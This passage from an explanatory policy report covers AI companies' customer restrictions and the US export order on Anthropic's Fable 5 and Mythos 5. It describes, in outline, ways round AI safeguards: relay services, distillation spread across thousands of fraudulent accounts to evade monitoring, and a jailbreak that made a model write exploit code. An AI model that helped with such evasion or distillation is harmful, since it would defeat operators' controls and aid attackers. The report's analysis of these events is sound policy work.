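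He overstated the companies' power. Alabama, Louisiana and South Carolina have shown that a state can execute people without a manufacturer's drugs if officials accept a method that looks more violent. The companies refuse to supply their own products but do not forbid the punishment. A state that objects could also pass a law requiring manufacturers to sell to it. It would then have to defend that law openly, instead of having a prison pharmacist pretend the drugs are for patients.

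The objection is stronger when a refusal covers an entire market. If one manufacturer refuses to sell to a prison, the prison can buy elsewhere. But by 2016, according to Reprieve, every FDA-approved manufacturer of a potential execution drug had blocked sales for executions. No legislature had voted for that result, and no court could review it. The companies made their decisions separately, under pressure from the same campaigners, investors and journalists. Anyone who welcomes the result has to consider whether they would also accept an industry-wide refusal to supply a lawful public service they support, such as abortion or vaccination.

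## How do AI companies restrict customers, and do the limits hold?

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of the product, unlike a drug maker, which loses track of a vial once a wholesaler has it. Customers send requests over the internet and receive only the model's answers, so the company can refuse further requests at any time, much as SpaceX can block a Starlink terminal. AI companies can easily cut off a customer they have identified, but they have had far more trouble identifying customers who hide.

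### How a company screens customers it never meets

Customers reach a model in three ways. Individuals subscribe to an app. Businesses connect their own software through a programming interface, or API, and pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Others buy access through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which signs up the customer, so the AI company depends on the cloud company's checks, as Pfizer depends on its wholesalers.

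| Measure | What the company looks at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country block | Internet address, phone number, payment card | Traffic can pass through a permitted country |
| Ownership test | Parent companies, shareholdings, control of the board | Staff can sign up as private individuals |
| Identity check | Government documents, company records | The person who signs up may be acting for someone else |
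| Account monitoring | Volume, timing and content of requests | A user can spread activity over many accounts |
| Staged access | Each applicant, before it gets the model | One careless partner can let outsiders in |
| Termination | Evidence that a customer broke the terms | The customer can return under another name or change supplier |

Companies usually combine several kinds of restriction. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued ID before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. It accepts each ID for only one organisation in any 90-day period. This makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts, but a genuine ID doesn't show who is paying the person who holds it.

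### Country blocks and Anthropic's ownership test

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves, which leaves out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from places not on the list. Google has a similar list for developers using its Gemini models, and mainland China is not on it. Both lists go by the customer's location, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore could sign up like any other Singapore firm.

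On 4 September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, barred any organisation controlled through ownership by a country where Claude is unavailable, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such a country. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI had already refused customers located in China, so only the ownership test was new, and BIS had already been applying that test to chip shipments.

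Suppose a Shanghai group owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Malaysia. The group's share of the Malaysian firm is only 36 per cent, but it can outvote the other owners at each level. Anthropic's restriction is based on control, with majority ownership as one example, so it would probably cover this firm. It might also cover a firm whose largest Chinese shareholder has 40 per cent and appoints the board. Anthropic itself decides whether such firms are covered.

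Anthropic gave several reasons for barring companies majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Subsidiaries abroad could use Claude to build products that end up with the Chinese armed forces, or to improve rival models and compete with companies from the United States and allied countries. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule might cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that competitors could pick up some of the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so the loss would be noticeable but affordable.

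Some of the customers who complied were large American banks. Goldman Sachs cut off its Hong Kong staff from Claude in April 2026 and JPMorgan Chase did the same in June, both because they read Anthropic's terms strictly (Lo 2026, *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*). Such banks have reputations to protect and lawyers who read suppliers' terms. The rule therefore had its clearest effect on customers that Anthropic had little reason to fear.

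### How Ant and ByteDance kept using Claude

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies still had access to Claude. Ant Group, a payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its internal network, which connects to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Anthropic had written its ownership rule almost ten months earlier to stop this kind of arrangement.

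Five employees of ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, said it did not provide access to Claude but had begun in 2026 to reimburse engineers for personal subscriptions, according to 信報財經新聞's *Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026). An ownership test cannot detect this because the customer on record is an individual. Other Chinese companies had their foreign subsidiaries buy Claude through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where Microsoft deals with the customer.

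Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* notes that the firms' workarounds reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. Toshiba Machine's managers were prosecuted for lying about their exports, whereas the most Anthropic could readily do to a ByteDance engineer was close the account.

Anthropic stepped up its checks by looking for clues such as the time zone set on a user's computer. It reportedly asks for government identity documents when an account looks suspicious, and it blocks payments from Chinese banks. In a statement quoted in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), the company said it worked with its partners to find and ban accounts. It added that no other leading AI company restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including their subsidiaries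 abroad. If so, Ant's Singapore entity could buy a comparable American model from a competitor without hiding its identity.

### Relay services

Smaller users in China often go through a relay service, or "transfer station", which holds accounts abroad and passes customers' requests through them. The AI company sees only the relay. In September 2026 the security firm Team Cymru said it had confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and the number later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The relays were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 per cent, so blocking one hosting company would have had little effect.

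The number of relays is weaker evidence of how customers use them. Seventeen of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. Team Cymru thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests. The ratio also fits ordinary programming, because coding tools send a model large amounts of existing code and get back short changes.

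Estimates of the size of the business are less reliable. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports tens of thousands of resellers nationwide and says that six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building were in the trade. IANS, an Indian news agency, took this from a South Korean newspaper, which drew partly on the American outlet The Information.

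Restrictions normally make a product more expensive, but some relays sell access for a tenth of the official price or less. They can do so because many exploit free trials or stolen payment details, or resell their customers' data, operators and a lawyer told 中国新闻周刊 (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026). Some relays secretly substitute a weaker model for the one advertised, and researchers who tested more than 400 found nine that inserted malicious code into the answers. A Chinese programmer can therefore buy cheap access to something sold as Claude without knowing whether it is Claude or who is reading the code. A careful company or a military laboratory would have more reason than a student to avoid relays.

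China's government has also acted against relays, for its own reasons. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that some operators kept user data without proper encryption and might leak or sell it. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). A month earlier, a Shanghai operator posted that police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and that he expected to be convicted. Wholesalers began to require a state internet licence from anyone who wanted to resell.

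Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai criminal lawyer, told 中国新闻周刊 that getting round a foreign platform's technical protections might count as intrusion into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. Unlike Anthropic, Chinese police can reach the relay operators, so a sustained campaign by Beijing could enforce Anthropic's country block better than the company has. But Team Cymru was still finding thousands of relays in late August, well after the ministry's warning.

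### Complaints that rivals trained on the answers

Customers can also use a model to build a competing one through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities for much less than the original research cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to train competing models this way, wherever the customer lives.

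OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed some 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek got most of the headlines. In June Anthropic wrote to US senators alleging that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold about 29 million exchanges in a single campaign.

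Monitoring missed so much for so long partly because the activity was spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, and the Alibaba figures come to about 1,150. A busy programmer could produce as many in a few weeks, so no single account would necessarily have looked odd, and Anthropic had to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike.

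Only Anthropic has the complete logs, and it has a commercial interest in the accusation. In September 2026, however, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, jointly warned that Chinese AI firms were distilling American models on a large scale. Outsiders cannot tell how much the firms gained from Claude's answers, because the firms also had their own researchers, published papers and chips.

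Distillation is a form of diversion that earlier sellers rarely faced. Even if Anthropic closes all 25,000 accounts, the student model keeps the capabilities it gained, just as Japan kept the aircraft drawings it had licensed before 1938. Anthropic also warns that distilled models may lack its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to one model before anyone had misused it. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding software flaws that the company held back a public release. Instead, it gave the model to a small set of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Willison's (2026) summary, the company's reason was that the software industry needed time to prepare.

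The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A list of these flaws can be used to repair systems or to break into them. Defenders who get the list first can repair the flaws before attackers find them.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make hardware (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom) and two sell security software (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The funding mattered because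 much widely used code is maintained by volunteers, who could not have paid $125 per million units of text the model writes.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding the power, water, health care and communications sectors. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company admits applicants mainly on the basis of how much damage a successful attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, because someone who broke into one partner's systems could gain access to the model.

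Anthropic expected to keep this capability from attackers only briefly, predicting that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. The delay was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws and get used to working faster. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the slow part had become checking and reporting them and getting repairs installed. The number of flaws fixed before other companies caught up would therefore be a better measure of what the delay achieved than the number found.

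About 200 organisations had access by June, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteers would eventually need such tools. Organisations outside the programme, such as a small hospital supplier or a foreign ministry, got only the fixes that partners chose to publish. OpenAI took a somewhat broader approach in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions after an identity check.

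Staged access has lasted longer than one model: Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5.1 and later versions to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though a government order briefly cut off the partners' access to Mythos 5 in June. Glasswing had the best record of any restriction described in this section because Anthropic chose each customer before delivery, so it did not have to find forbidden users among millions of accounts.

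### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company that restricts how customers use its technology has to learn what they are doing with it. The most useful case comes from cloud storage and AI services. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the archive was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

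Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employees protested, the company said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. They examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, but not the customer's files, because the company said its privacy commitments prevented it. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

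The unit had apparently moved the archive, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft made that decision. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon did not comment. An Israeli official said the cut-off would not damage the army's operations. Microsoft's refusal was unusual for a company of its size. The unit had to move its data in a hurry, but the surveillance did not visibly change. Microsoft also continued to sell the Israeli military other services, including cybersecurity.

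Microsoft could have stopped the storage years earlier only if it had known about it. Its contract barred the customer from misusing the service but also barred Microsoft from looking at the customer's files, which made the ban on misuse hard to enforce. Blue Coat could have found its appliances in Damascus from automatic status messages, but Microsoft could not tell from file sizes and invoices whose calls were in an archive.

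The wording of the terms can also be a problem. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues that AI companies keep their rules on military use deliberately vague so that their leaders are free to decide later. She wrote *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and her main example is OpenAI. The company banned all military use when she joined in 2021 and replaced the ban with looser terms in 2024. When Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open models, the company said the use would have to comply with its policy. Shoker points out that compliance depends on whether turning a commander's speech into instructions for a drone counts as helping to build a weapon. OpenAI would also struggle to check, since anyone can run an open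 model on their own machines. Google went further in February 2025 and dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

### Facial recognition after 2020

The best-known earlier refusals of this kind followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. Within a few days that June, three large companies restricted sales of facial recognition to American police. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition software for one year, to give Congress time to pass a law. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law existed.

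Congress has not passed a law governing police use of facial recognition. In 2021 Amazon indefinitely extended its halt on police use of Rekognition, its face-matching software, and in 2024 Microsoft barred American police departments from using its version of OpenAI's models for facial recognition. The companies' limits were narrower than they had sounded. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon said its halt applied to police use of face matching in criminal investigations and did not say whether the project broke it.

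The police lost little, because these companies had never been their main suppliers. Specialist firms such as NEC and Idemia kept selling, as did Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from websites. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. In a 2021 survey by Congress's audit office, 20 of 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers said they used facial recognition.

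San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and other cities followed. These bans cover every supplier, which a single company's refusal to sell cannot do. Even so, the Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

### How good are the substitutes?

A buyer whom Anthropic refuses can try another American company or download an open-weight model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The research institute Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A bank, ministry or army can run DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers, where no company can switch them off or enforce a usage policy.

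American companies use Chinese models too, although they are free to buy Claude. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said his company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* also gives cost as the reason American companies adopt DeepSeek, whose models they can run on hardware they already own without paying for a licence.

TechRadar contrasts them with the Chinese developers who seek cheap access to American models. The two groups probably want different things. An open-weight model that costs a fraction as much is good enough for sorting customer messages. For difficult programming, where a slightly better model saves hours, Chinese engineers put up with unreliable relays to get Claude even though they could download Chinese models for free. Their choice is good evidence that the Chinese models were still worse for this work in 2026.

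The restrictions may also help the substitutes improve. Chinese developers could not legally buy ChatGPT, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links this to the growth of Chinese-made models. Lo similarly expects foreign buyers in general to switch to "good enough" Chinese models if American ones become hard to get. He was writing about the June 2026 order, but customers have the same reason to worry about a company that may change its terms. The restrictions are a weaker explanation for why Chinese models improved, since Beijing's subsidies, a large home market and the chip controls also encouraged their development.

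Anthropic gives military and intelligence use as its first concern, but Chinese models' lag matters only for some of those tasks. An army office can translate or summarise documents with a Chinese model, and will prefer one that keeps its files within the country. The lag matters for finding flaws in an enemy's software, because a few months' lead can decide who finds a flaw first. The security case is therefore stronger for the narrow restriction on Mythos than for the broad restriction on ordinary Claude accounts.

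### Do the rules protect market position?

Critics suspect that AI companies present commercial self-interest as security. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Some facts about Anthropic fit this suspicion. In its 2025 announcement, the company listed competition from Chinese firms among its reasons for the ownership test and asked the government for strong export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for technological sanctions on China. Several of the first partners to get Mythos, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have also invested in Anthropic.

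The charge fits some rules better than others. A ban on training rival models plainly protects the company's product, whatever else it does, though it may not protect it from much. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Fortune (2026) that if Alibaba did copy Claude, this could even confirm the value of the original. He compared choosing between the two to choosing between a used car and a new one.

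The ownership test is harder to explain as a way to prevent copying. It excludes Chinese-owned retailers and game studios that will never build a rival to Claude, and sends their business to OpenAI and Google. A company that cared only about copying could have kept those customers and relied on the ban on training, which already applied to everyone. There may also be a simpler explanation than favouritism for the Glasswing list, since the same few companies that invest in AI laboratories also write the operating systems, browsers and cloud software that attackers most want to break.

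## When has a state turned a company's restriction into law?

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations could use its Mythos models. For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department made that choice instead, and it also cut off access to Fable 5, a more restricted version that Anthropic had just released to the public. Governments rarely take over a seller's restrictions so directly. The 1940 Export Control Act did so for war materials, two years after officials first asked aircraft makers to hold back sales. Governments have more gradually written rules around the common procedure that companies making DNA to order have used to screen orders since 2009.

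### From a voluntary order to a licence requirement

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, based on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then let officials examine the model for up to 30 days before other partners got it, and work with the government to choose those partners.

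Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, calls what followed a "stark contradiction" of this clause. But the clause limits only what agencies may do under that part of the order, and another clause preserves their existing powers under other laws. Commerce used such powers ten days later.

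On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Both accounts may be true, since the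 officials who tested the model may not have been the ones who later wanted a pause.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Americans lost access even though the order did not forbid them to use the models. Similarly, Americans ended up with weak encryption in the 1990s because browser makers could not easily separate them from foreigners.

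Many customers had built the models into their own software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned them to check for tools that automatically switch to the newest model. If such a tool sent a foreign employee's request to Fable 5, the employer might have made an unlicensed export without anyone choosing the model.

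| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions that the government had approved |
| From 1 July | The public, with a stricter classifier | A set of US organisations, with others to follow after talks with officials |

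### What changed between 12 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on Monday 15 June, and the two sides talked almost every day. The day before that meeting, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic spent part of the time testing the Amazon researchers' findings. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than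 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. By Anthropic's account, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Organisations named in an annex no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

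The second letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, although it was the version with more safeguards. This makes more sense as a decision about customers, because the government could vet a hundred institutions but not everyone who might open a Fable 5 account.

Lutnick withdrew all the licence requirements on 30 June. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce could bring the requirements back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research.

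The underlying model was the same on 30 June as on 12 June. The public record shows a stricter classifier, further testing and a set of promises, but not how much weight officials gave to each. After the legal withdrawal, Anthropic no longer needed a licence but had not regained sole control over which customers got the model. The company said it was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, would get Mythos 5 back.

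### The government's reasons

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. An official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Semafor had reported a further worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

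The diversion argument had evidence behind it, since Chinese companies were already getting around Anthropic's own restrictions on Claude. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and conceded that probably no developer could make a model immune to every jailbreak. Fable 5 runs on the same model, so only its safeguards kept hostile users from those abilities. Once an attacker has a list of software flaws, nobody can take it back. Officials also said they had first asked for a voluntary pause.

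Anthropic countered that the jailbreak allowed only routine defensive work. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the Amazon finding fell within that margin. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, withholding Fable 5 did not keep that capability from a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the examples in the report, not everything a more skilled user might have done with the same technique. The government has not published a technical case that outsiders could check against Anthropic's.

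The disagreement was about how much a narrow jailbreak indicates about the chance of a broad one. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much more they let a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others can discover them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. A shared scale would let officials and companies argue about a score before a shutdown, but the companies would be helping to write the standard officials use to judge them.

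### The legal grounds and the doubts about them

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the June letter. The first is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a military-intelligence rule in the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a person that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries.

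Lawyers' first doubt was whether anything had been exported. A customer who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The BIS opinions that had left chip rental uncontrolled, and one from 2011, also left software uncontrolled if the customer did not receive the technology or source code, and they were still on the agency's website. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is some evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes write bills to settle an argument about powers an agency may already have.

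It is also unclear what kind of item a model is. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify what the models were necessary for. The government could reply that a model able to write working exploits supplies such information. That argument would better support controlling certain answers than controlling every conversation with the model.

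The letter's worldwide scope was the hardest part to defend. The military-intelligence rule names countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to a Canadian programmer and a British government laboratory. According to Just Security, BIS normally uses these letters to require licences for dealings with specific customers. The government has a partial answer, because a product can be diverted through any country, but the same reasoning would justify requiring a worldwide licence for almost any product that people resell.

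Before controlling a technology under section 4817, officials are also supposed to weigh its development abroad, the effect of controls on American research, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. Cremean had concluded in 2025 that controls on AI software would do poorly on these tests. The section also calls for consultation between agencies and public comment. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would make him lift the order. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem.

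The government's best legal argument is that the section expressly allows interim controls and gives informing a person that a licence is required as an example. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Commerce had used the section in published rules, including a 2021 control on software for DNA synthesisers, so only applying it privately to one company was new. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course, with BIS putting the technology in a temporary class of its control list and publishing the features that make a model a concern. That could be nearly as quick as a letter, and other developers could see whether the control applied to them.

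### The customer lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The order had cut off the company's Canadian developers working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company wanted the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

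Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That was probably an overstatement, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and older Claude models still worked. Legion's statutory argument was stronger. But Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and courts do not usually rule on an order that is no longer in force. The government had avoided a final ruling in Bernstein's encryption case in the same way. Legion could point out, however, that Lutnick had reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again.

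### An unpublished framework for new models

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to the public as planned. It said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. No letter from Commerce to OpenAI is publicly known, so the delay was legally the company's own decision, as the aircraft makers' refusals were in 1938.

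The law firm Ropes & Gray had made a similar prediction from the 2 June order alone, warning in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order's review periods and lists of partners could become requirements in practice. On 3 August the White House confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and said it would discuss the framework with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials would not reveal who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

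The Center for American Progress argues that these steps add up to licensing without a law. It worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give political allies early access, without outsiders knowing the standard. It offers no evidence that this has happened. It accepts that another administration might reasonably have acted against Mythos, but it wants Congress to create a power to restrict models temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. The dispute is therefore mostly about procedure. Secrecy can protect details of hacking tests, but it is harder to justify for deadlines, appeals and the rules for choosing partners.

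Measured by the four outcomes, the June order achieved complete compliance within hours. It also denied the models to people the government had no reason to fear, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing them at the time. The delay lasted eighteen days. No public evidence shows that a hostile buyer lost anything or changed its conduct, but two sellers changed how they release models.

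### The control on model weights

BIS had already written a different kind of control on AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a level that few if any models had then reached. Companies based in the United States and close allies could use an exception for many destinations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one, because buyers could already get the stronger open model.

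This rule would have given legal force to something the leading American companies already did. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models secret for commercial reasons and sold only access to the models. The rule would have mattered mainly if a company wanted to store weights in a data centre abroad or later decided to sell them.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the entire AI Diffusion Rule because it would have "stifled American innovation". It left the rule on the books, unenforced, for another eighteen months. During that time the administration, which had found the rule's published control on model weights too burdensome, imposed a broader control by letter that covered any foreign user, even one who only typed a question. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that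 the formal repeal came in November 2026, in the same rule that restricts Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips.

The November rule avoids the letter's legal problem by controlling the chips, over which BIS plainly has authority. BIS therefore did not need to decide whether using a computer remotely is an export, and it also left open whether using a model is one. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so BIS, the agency responsible for export licences, was not its main author.

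### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not be affected, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft explicitly exempts this remote use, reaching the opposite result on a question that the American letter left to lawyers.

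The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemptions matter because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have won foreign users largely by letting them download models. The draft has no provision for recovering models that users have already downloaded.

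In August 2020 Beijing used a similar list to restrict exports of technology for personalised recommendations, which gave it a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok. The new list could give it the same power if a foreign buyer wanted a Chinese AI company, its engineers or its unpublished models. ChinaTalk reported in October that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect. This lets officials see what companies are sending abroad before deciding what to forbid.

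### How companies screen orders for DNA

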